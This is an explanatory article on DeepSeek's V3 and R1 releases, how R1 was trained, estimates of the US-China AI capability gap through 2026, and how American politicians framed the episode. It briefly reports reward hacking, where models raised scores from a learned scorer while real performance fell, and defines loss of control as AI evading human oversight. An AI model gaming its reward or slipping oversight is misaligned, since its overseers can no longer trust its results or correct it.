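# DeepSeek's January 2025 releases and how American and Chinese elites framed AI risk

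## What did DeepSeek release, and how did each side see AI risk beforehand?

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, released a language model called R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. Within a week, DeepSeek's chat app led Apple's download ranking in the United States, and Nvidia, the American designer of the chips on which most such models run, had suffered the largest one-day loss of market value of any Wall Street company up to then. American politicians and investors called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that made the United States fear it had fallen behind. In China, R1 became a source of national pride, and "DeepSeek moment" became a common label for its success and for later Chinese models that do much with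 few resources.

The episode also raises the question of whether the excitement drew attention away from the danger that people lose control of advanced AI. Two gaps are easy to confuse. The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, in test scores or in months. The concern gap is the difference between how much American and Chinese elites worry about loss of control. Elites here are senior officials, legislators, leading company executives, and the scientists and policy advisers they listen to. R1 was clearly relevant to the capability gap. Whether it changed the concern gap is harder to tell, and depends partly on what each side already thought.

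### The company and its releases

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using computer models, set up DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money. That May, the Chinese business outlet 暗涌Waves asked him why a hedge fund would want to build language models. He answered that the work had no direct link to finance, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) was probably among the hardest things his team could try next (暗涌Waves, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023). Fortune (2025), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Liang had begun buying thousands of Nvidia processors in 2021, before the United States limited sales of advanced chips to China.

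A second interview, from July 2024, is available in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Liang said there that money had never been the company's problem and that the chip bans were. ChinaTalk's editors added that DeepSeek's mission statement, unlike those of earlier companies with the same goal, mentions only curiosity about AGI and leaves out safety, competition and the stakes for humanity. (A mission statement is thin evidence of what people inside a company worry about.)

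Specialists knew the company well before January 2025. In May 2024 it had set off a price war among Chinese developers by charging about one-seventieth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo cost to run. In November it put a preview of R1 on the web, which *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, judged comparable to OpenAI's o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. The main releases followed over the next two months:

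- 25–26 December 2024. DeepSeek put V3, a general-purpose model, online on Christmas Day without a word of explanation. The programmer Simon Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, noted that the files filled 688 gigabytes. The next day DeepSeek (2024) announced the model and gave its size as 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, of which 37 billion are active at a time.
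- 13–15 January 2025. The chat app came out, free and running on V3. Pandaily's *AI Assistant DeepSeek Official App Launched* dates the iPhone version to 13 January; DeepSeek (2025) announced the app for both iPhone and Android on the 15th.
- 20 January. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 together with six smaller models derived from it, and made R1 available in the app the same day. It also published R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor.
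- 23–26 January. By the Thursday, according to Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025), the United States accounted for 15 percent of iPhone downloads and China for 35 percent. (On Google's store Algeria and Egypt led, which puzzled the analyst who compiled the figures.) By the Sunday the app stood second in the American App Store, just behind ChatGPT.
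- 27 January. The app passed ChatGPT, and technology shares fell.

The first American shock was financial, and it came a full week after the model's release. Nvidia closed that Monday just under 17 percent down, a loss of $593 billion, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained its models for a fraction of what American companies spent. If that held generally, one economist told the paper, the industry might need fewer chips, power stations and data centres. The same shares had rallied the previous Wednesday on President Trump's announcement of Stargate, a private plan to put $500 billion into AI infrastructure.

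### Reasoning models, open weights and distillation

R1 is a reasoning model, which means that DeepSeek trained it to work through intermediate steps before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper, describes the training. DeepSeek started from V3's base version and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. The model made sixteen attempts at each problem, and a program scored them by fixed rules, such as whether the final number was correct or the code passed its tests. Training then made the attempts that beat their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but over some ten thousand rounds its accuracy on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its written working also grew much longer, and it went back to check earlier steps more often.

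This stage produced R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, more training of the same kind, and a final stage that rewarded helpful and harmless answers. To train for harmlessness, the company collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", where safety meant what a chatbot may say to a user.

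*DeepSeek-R1* also briefly mentions a problem closer to loss of control, which it treats as a practical obstacle to training. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to score answers to the reasoning problems, because in large-scale training models tend to find ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Much of the worry about controlling advanced AI starts from the same observation, that a system optimised for a score may reach it in a way its makers did not intend.

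R1 is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters (the "weights"), run them on their own machines and modify them. DeepSeek published them under the MIT License, which permits commercial use, and described the release as "fully open-source". "Open-weight" is more exact because the company did not release its training data. Openness matters to the safety argument because it lets outsiders study the model, but also prevents the developer from recalling or repairing copies that others have downloaded.

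Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. DeepSeek made its six small models this way, by training open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on text that R1 had generated. DeepSeek reported that the two largest matched OpenAI's o1-mini. Under the licence terms, others could also use R1's outputs to train their own models.

### What "loss of control" means

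Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily correct or stop them. People also use "AI risk" to mean misuse, censorship or data security. Misuse is a person doing harm with a system that works as that person wants, for example to write malicious code. Censorship is a developer or government making a model withhold or slant its answers. Data security concerns who can see what users type. In all three cases somebody is in control, and the objection is to who that is or what they do with it. An American senator alarmed about a Chinese app's servers and a Chinese regulator alarmed about politically unwelcome text may therefore both speak of AI risk without meaning loss of control.

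The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio 2025), the best-known attempt at an international reference on the subject, draws the same lines. This survey by 96 experts, published in the same month as R1, classes loss of control as a malfunction, cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use, and privacy as a systemic risk. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finished the text on 5 December 2024 and then added a note on later developments. The note is mostly about o3, a new OpenAI model whose test results he thought were relevant to several risks, including loss of control. It mentions R1 in one sentence, as a sign that researchers were making such models cheaper to run.

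Definitions of loss of control differ in some details, and the main disagreement, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out, is about whether control can be regained. Bengio's experts meant systems that escape everyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could be temporary. The 2026 edition of the safety report, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

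*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) follows Bengio's experts in separating active loss of control, where a system's behavior gets around human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer follow or reverse them. Competitive pressure is one of the causes given for the passive kind, which is partly why a race between two countries might matter.

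### The United States before 2025

By late 2024, American policy gave modest but official recognition to the risk of losing control of AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It listed the possibility that such models could evade human control through deception as a danger, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute to develop tests, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their new models. These measures depended on the White House and the companies' consent. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so a new president could undo most of them by executive order.

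Congress had discussed long-term AI risk, though. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, ran a series of "AI Insight Forums" at which senators heard from executives, researchers and advocates. One day that December, the morning forum covered long-term risk and how to guard against "AI doomsday scenarios". The afternoon forum covered national security, including "the risks if we fall behind the Chinese government", as Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*. He introduced both topics in the same short speech and did not suggest that they might conflict.

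The race with China was the older and better established of the two ideas about AI circulating in Washington when R1 arrived. American officials and technology executives had been describing AI as a contest with China since 2017, when Beijing published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. The export controls of October 2022 turned that framing into policy.

### China before 2025

In 2023 and 2024, Beijing was trying to catch up in AI. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes Chinese AI policy as a cycle in which leaders loosen the rules to help companies grow when they feel behind and tighten them when they feel strong. Leaders saw that they were behind when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, during a property crisis and just after the United States imposed chip controls. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed making companies guarantee that all their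 training data and output were true and accurate, which no developer could have done. After scholars objected publicly and Baidu and other companies lobbied privately, the regulator issued softer final rules that July. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, used a saying from Party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," to title her analysis.

What those rules guarded against was mostly unwelcome information. Concern about catastrophe came from a small number of scientists, some of them very senior. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three:

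- Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on the dangers of AGI and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models.
- Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued that safety should advance at the same rate as capability, and his laboratory does a good deal of China's research on the subject.
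- Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while these were still primitive. His examples were bias and deepfakes, so he was using the phrase more loosely than Huang would.

Chinese scientists rarely contradict Party policy in public, so it is fair to ask how far to trust such statements. Logogram argues that they were unlikely to be a show for foreigners, because most were made in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, on an issue where the leadership had not yet settled on a position. That seems right, but the statements may not have had much influence. Logogram notes that Huang's own academy has produced little safety research.

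One useful survey of opinion a step below the top is Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, which questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Much of the Chinese elite comes from these two universities. Eighty percent of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85 percent wanted the government to regulate it. Only 17 percent agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64 percent disagreed. These results are hard to compare with a YouGov poll in which 44 percent of American adults called AI-caused extinction at least somewhat likely, because students at two universities are a poor match for a national sample. Also, when another American poll asked people to rank possible causes of extinction, AI came last, as it did among the Chinese students. Corvino and Li acknowledge that some students may have given the answers they thought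 safe.

The two governments had begun to discuss AI risk directly. In November 2023, China joined the United States and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Later that month, Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024 and led to no joint statement. By their own accounts, the American side raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese side protested against American restrictions.

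Two months later the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee that sets economic policy for years ahead, adopted a decision on reform. The decision included "building AI safety oversight systems", in Corvino and Li's translation. They read this as a sign that China was taking the risks more seriously, and it did put the subject into a document that ministries have to act on. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and covers deepfakes and data leaks as well as a system nobody can switch off. The decision also lists AI among the eight technologies that the leadership considered critical to China's modernisation.

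## How much of the American lead did R1 remove, then and since?

R1 removed nearly all of the lead that American companies had shown in public in competition mathematics and programming puzzles, but much less of their lead in factual knowledge and some practical software work. Estimates of the overall gap in early 2025 range from seven to ten months. Estimates from 2026 range from three to nine months, and people looking at the same Chinese models disagree about whether the gap is shrinking, steady or growing.

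### R1's scores against o1

R1's natural rival was o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. The table also includes V3 because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base version, so the difference between V3 and R1 gives a rough idea of what the reasoning training added.

| Test | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, % correct) | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
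| MATH-500 (mathematics, % correct) | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems, % correct) | 36.2 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems, % solved) | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science, % correct) | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical coding, % correct) | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
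| SimpleQA (obscure facts, % correct) | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

The first five rows are close to a tie, and o1 is clearly ahead in the last three. The gap is widest on obscure facts, which a model presumably learns from the text used in its initial training, so later training in reasoning helps little with recalling them.

Small differences in the table mean little. DeepSeek ran R1's tests itself but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China. Some test questions may also have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics tests, but it acknowledged that its filter could not catch paraphrases and that tests published before 2024 might be affected. Some outside evidence did come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. R1 shared first place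 there with o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025, after the site corrected for length and formatting.

R1 also had weaknesses that became more important later. It could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. DeepSeek had done little of the new training on software engineering because each attempt takes a long time to check.

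### How checkable answers produced the reasoning

DeepSeek's method of favouring the attempts that beat their group's average is called Group Relative Policy Optimization. Each round of R1-Zero's training covered 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. A program converted each attempt's reward, *r*, into an "advantage", which measures how far the reward was above or below the average for that problem: A = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation. The size of the advantage determined how strongly training pushed the model towards or away from an answer. To keep the changes small, DeepSeek limited how far each update could go and penalised the model for drifting from a recent copy of itself.

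If the model gets a problem right in four of its sixteen attempts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is almost 3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem strongly affects training. If all sixteen attempts succeed, or all fail, the rewards are identical and the model has nothing to learn from them.

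Using the group average also kept the method's computing needs low. The usual alternative is to train a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out. DeepSeek dropped that network and compared each of the sixteen attempts with their average instead.

The reward did not directly encourage long or careful working, but longer working led to more right answers, so training favoured it. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent over the 10,400 rounds. DeepSeek presents this as something the model developed on its own, which is mostly fair. But "wait" became common only after round 8,000, and at round 8,200 the engineers doubled the permitted length of an answer, at which point accuracy also jumped. The longer limit may therefore explain some of the change that DeepSeek describes as spontaneous.

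To turn R1-Zero into a product, DeepSeek first taught it to write readable reasoning, and its AIME score fell from 77.9 to 59.0. Another round of training on checkable answers raised the score to 74.0. DeepSeek then had the model write several answers to each of many problems and kept the roughly 600,000 correct ones. It trained the model on these and on 200,000 examples of ordinary tasks such as writing and translation. The finished R1 scored 79.8.

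Helpfulness has no answer key, so DeepSeek used a second network to score the model's answers, and this led to reward hacking. In one experiment, the scores kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. DeepSeek limited the damage by using these scores as rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds, but it lists reward hacking as an open problem.

So the recipe needed a strong base model, a large stock of problems with known answers and fairly little computing. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, judges the reinforcement learning to be R1's real improvement over V3 and notes that many of the efficiency techniques R1 relied on dated from DeepSeek's earlier models. An American lead based on knowing this recipe could not last long, and once DeepSeek published it, any well-equipped laboratory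 could try it.

### What $5.6 million paid for

The $5.576 million figure that frightened investors comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is an estimate of the cost of training V3, not R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which are weaker than H100s and which Chinese firms could buy legally until October 2023. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took 2.664 million of those hours, or less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

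The report itself warns that the sum covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. More fully, it omits:

- the purchase of the chips, since the $2 is a notional rent
- salaries
- runs that failed or that only tested an idea
- DeepSeek's earlier models, in which it had worked out most of V3's design
- the R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3 in the last stage, which the report puts at only 5,000 chip-hours

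R1's own cost was not publicly known until September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. The supplement put it at $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. This covered 147,000 chip-hours, with 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for the supervised examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. The figure again excludes preparatory work, in this case trials on a smaller model with different chips. Adding the $294,000 to V3's cost gives about $5.9 million for the computing in the final runs of both models.

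The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's size and the usual rules for training data that such a model should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. Outsiders can check the model's size but not how much text it was trained on, so the estimate shows only that the figure is plausible.

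Investors mistakenly compared one training run with the budgets of whole companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wrote that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned some 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the big American companies had two or three times as many. A fair comparison of single runs still favours DeepSeek by a wide margin. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.8 million hours with the 30.8 million that Meta used, on better chips, to train a Llama model of similar or lower quality.

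### Was it a Sputnik moment?

Several analysts accepted that DeepSeek had done something impressive but rejected the comparison with Sputnik in 1957. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank on innovation policy, made this case to a House subcommittee on 8 April 2025. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) argued that Sputnik was a leap ahead of anything the United States had, whereas DeepSeek's best work matched American models from about eight months earlier. The Soviet Union built its satellite with its own closed technology, while DeepSeek used American chips and research to make its models and then gave them away.

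Fist based his eight-month estimate on a comparison of V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cited Amodei among his sources, so the two men's estimates are hardly independent. They also leave out R1, which was released about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. Both lags can be right, because DeepSeek was further behind in building base models than in teaching them to reason.

Sputnik is also remembered as a surprise, and Fist's testimony partly supports the comparison on that point. The release caught Washington off guard even though DeepSeek had published its research and was known to use American chips. Fist pointed out that officials at first had only DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do, and he asked for a government team that could assess foreign models before they made the news.

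He also proposed a research programme on the scale of the Human Genome Project for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. His reasons concerned more precise control over AI systems, hidden backdoors, military use and the appeal of reliable American products to foreign buyers. He was thus using the contest with China to argue for work that bears on loss of control.

Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thought the real change was efficiency. In CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* he wrote that R1 was not a Sputnik moment yet, but that the next Chinese advance could be one if the United States did not invest in infrastructure and open models. He expected cheaper training to raise the demand for chips, because more people would train models. R1 also proved to him that export controls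 "cannot kill innovation", and he wanted narrower rules, better enforced, in place of blanket ones. (He suggested too that Beijing had probably orchestrated R1 and three other Chinese releases that month, but offered only their timing as evidence.)

Huw Roberts, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, answered the point about controls by noting that DeepSeek had bought its H800s before the United States banned their sale in October 2023. The tighter rules had therefore not had time to affect it. This seems to me the most important fact in the argument, though it does not answer the criticism of the original 2022 controls. Those limited DeepSeek to the weaker chip, and it still came close to the frontier.

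Amodei went further and argued that R1 made the controls more important. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he first claimed that V3's low cost was roughly what anyone in the field should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nine to twelve months old, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He estimated that V3 was worse than Sonnet by a factor of about two, so, using the fourfold figure, it should have cost about an eighth as much. If Sonnet cost $40 million, a figure within his range, a V3 that followed the trend would have cost $5 million.

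Amodei also argued that companies put such savings into better models, spending as much as before or more. An efficiency gain therefore helps most whoever has the most chips. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to take millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have those chips, he argued, but Chinese companies' access would depend on export controls, because a country can smuggle $1 billion worth of chips but hardly $100 billion worth.

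Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek's, and the factor of two and the cost of Sonnet are his own numbers, though Fist cites independent research for the fourfold yearly fall. In a discussion of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why the essay passes over R1-Zero, which the team behind a well-known reasoning test thought more significant than R1. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that better algorithms would let Chinese developers keep improving even under perfect controls. That is probably true, but Amodei could accept it, because he was arguing about the chips for much larger models. DeepSeek's success with 2,048 chips does not show that it could build those models without a million.

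Amodei's essay discusses machines more capable than people almost entirely in terms of which country will have them, and it treats AI that helps build better AI as a way for the leading country to stay ahead. It does not mention loss of control.

In RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Roberts took a real Sputnik moment to mean China overtaking the United States, which he thought unlikely in the medium term as long as larger models continued to be better. He saw two other routes. China might gain more from AI by using cheap models throughout its economy, which Americans would notice only slowly. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with a different approach, such as brain-inspired AI, if scaling stalled. The strongest Chinese challenges of the next two years instead came from bigger and better models of the familiar kind.

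### The gap since R1

Another Chinese developer, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until that June, tested it and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but still behind the leading American ones. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, had reported in September that DeepSeek's models were also behind.

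DeepSeek previewed its next major model, V4, in April 2026, fifteen months after R1. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) rated it level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI combined nine tests into one score using a method from school examinations, in which a pupil's chance of solving a question depends on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. Every 200 points on this scale triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

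Nearly all of that difference comes from three of the nine tests. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points in a set of hacking challenges, by 34 in moving software from one programming language to another, and by 33 in abstract puzzles. On the other six it was never more than seven points behind, and it tied on one mathematics contest. CAISI chose the tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 look bad. The software and puzzle questions were not public, so the gap may arise because Chinese developers train their models towards well-known public tests. Alternatively, the models could be weaker at long tasks with many steps. V4 was only seven points behind on SWE-bench Verified, which is public but also involves many steps, and this slightly favours the first explanation.

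The German outlet The Decoder was more sceptical of CAISI's chart, which shows the American lead growing. Its article *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI, as a US agency, probably had a political agenda. It compared the chart with the index from Artificial Analysis, a private company that ranks models, where the gap had stayed about the same.

The mood changed when the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 and V4 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. K3 topped a popular coding ranking within hours of its release. It came third on Artificial Analysis's index, and some commentators compared its arrival with DeepSeek's.

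By mid-September K3 had slipped to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). K3 had not changed, but American companies had released newer models. The article cites a report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI as evidence that China appeared to be erasing the American lead that year. It also quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile".

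K3 was also much weaker at hacking than its overall rank suggested. British and American government testers gave models 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, while K3 scored 32.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4. The American models gained full control of the target, the most serious level, in twenty tasks, and K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores measure what the models are capable of rather than what a customer would get. CAISI attached a wide margin of error to K3's cyber rating because the rating rested on this one test.

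Estimates of the American lead rose again in autumn 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch AI report that put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggested that the gap might reach nine months. By then the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that difference comes from a recent change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index.

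| Published | Source | What the estimate compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei | V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7–10 months |
| April 2025 | Fist | V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 with GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| Summer 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and V4 with closed models | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | open-weight with leading models | 3–6 months |
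| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese with Western models | up to 9 months |

The table's rows compare different things, so they shouldn't be read as a trend. The British and Mozilla figures cover open-weight models in general, the strongest of which are Chinese. I think the lag has mostly stayed between four and nine months since R1, and that these figures don't establish a lasting increase or decrease.

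### Why scores, months and computing power disagree

Test scores make the gap look smallest, because when the best models all score 95 percent or more, a real difference in ability shows up as a point or two. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind, the smallest gap on record. About a month later, the Artificial Analysis index put the best Chinese model 28 percent below the best American one. A figure like 3 percent is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it, since the same two models can be equally good at school mathematics and far apart in hacking.

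Measuring the lead in months avoids the ceiling, but the result depends on when it is measured. The lag drops when a strong Chinese model appears and then grows until the next one, so an estimate from July will tend to understate the American lead, and one from just after an American release will tend to overstate it. The meaning of a lag also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If American models improve twice as quickly as before, a steady lag of eight months represents twice the difference in ability. This is one way CAISI could find a widening gap while others find a constant one. All these estimates are based on public releases, so they leave out anything that companies on either side have not released.

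Computing power is an input to a model rather than an output, and a follower needs less of it than the leader did. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, matching a model from eight months ago costs about two-fifths as much as the original did, even if the follower adds no ideas of its own. Distillation can lower the cost further. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models on a large scale, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on this. DeepSeek acknowledges in its account of V3 that the web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include them deliberately.

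China can therefore have far fewer chips and still trail by only a few months. But chips also limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, and a shortage may take a year or two to show in the models. There were signs of a shortage by November 2026. After the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere in Asia, Z.ai reportedly postponed some releases, and DeepSeek was rewriting its software to run on Huawei chips.

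## How did Washington use the episode?

Most of the American politicians and executives who spoke about R1 in early 2025 used it to argue for things they already wanted. They called for tighter chip controls, lighter regulation, more power stations and data centres, and more open American models. Some of these demands contradicted each other.

### The first week

Politicians reacted to the stock market more than to the model. On Monday 27 January, Schumer, leader of the Democratic minority in the Senate, spoke of "today's announcement from China" in remarks that the Congressional Record printed as *Artificial Intelligence*. R1 had been out for a week, and the real news that day was the fall in technology shares. Schumer repeated the phrase "Sputnik moment", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an ally of President Trump, had used online, and warned that "we are going to fall behind"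 if Congress did not lead the way.

The next day, in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, Schumer said that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind "everywhere", and that DeepSeek's work was nothing compared with what would happen if China got to AGI first. He asked for laws and investments that would let the United States win. In December 2023, he had introduced forums on AI "doomsday scenarios" and on competition with China in a single speech, but neither of his January speeches mentions the doomsday scenarios. Both January speeches were short and responded to a Chinese product, so the omission is weak evidence that his priorities had changed.

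Trump took the news more calmly. He called it "a wake-up call for our industries" and also "good because you don't have to spend as much money" (Meyer 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). On the same Monday, he threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia's main supplier makes them. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Meyer that such tariffs would make American data centres much more expensive and so work against Trump's own AI drive.

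David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump had made his "AI czar", made the boldest claim about policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as writing that R1 showed Trump was right to rescind Biden's executive order on safety reporting, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Meyer objected that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules of its own. Sacks could reply that those rules mostly concern unwelcome information, so Chinese companies did not face the same duties. A bigger problem for his argument is that OpenAI previewed o1, the model R1 roughly matched, while the order was in force, and he named no American model that the order had delayed.

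Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, also wanted fewer rules, but he thought China had too many, whereas Sacks's reason was that China had none comparable. Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, argued that regulatory overreach had almost wiped out new Chinese start-ups, and that America should keep its own burdens low to preserve its advantage. He also wrote that Biden's order had tried to limit computing power and "bar open source", but the order did neither. It used a computing threshold to determine which developers had to report to the government, and it called for a study of open-weight models.

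### Opposite lessons from the same model

Senators were less sure. In Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wondered whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed, but still wanted ways to "preclude China from getting our most cutting-edge frontier models". Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blamed DeepSeek's progress on Biden's AI policies, which he said had "impeded" American leadership. Those policies included the chip controls, though Cruz may have meant other rules. Mike Rounds, another Republican, thought the country was "on the right track" and wanted incentives to keep companies building at home.

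R1 probably came too early to show whether the chip controls worked. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to have a real effect.

The contradiction was sharper on open models. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called DeepSeek's openness "good news" because American companies could build on the technology, if it was genuine. That same week, his Republican colleague Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property from China. Read literally, the bill would have stopped American companies from building on DeepSeek's technology.

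As well as restricting downloads, Hawley's bill would have banned exports of American AI technology to China, investment in Chinese companies that do AI research, and joint research with any Chinese company or university, according to Han in *Reacting to DeepSeek, US Senate bill would separate US and China efforts*. On that description, the ban would have covered joint research on AI safety. Hawley said that "every dollar and gig of data that flows into Chinese AI" would ultimately be used against the United States. But he had no confirmed cosponsors, and the bill is better evidence of the mood that week than of what Congress was likely to do.

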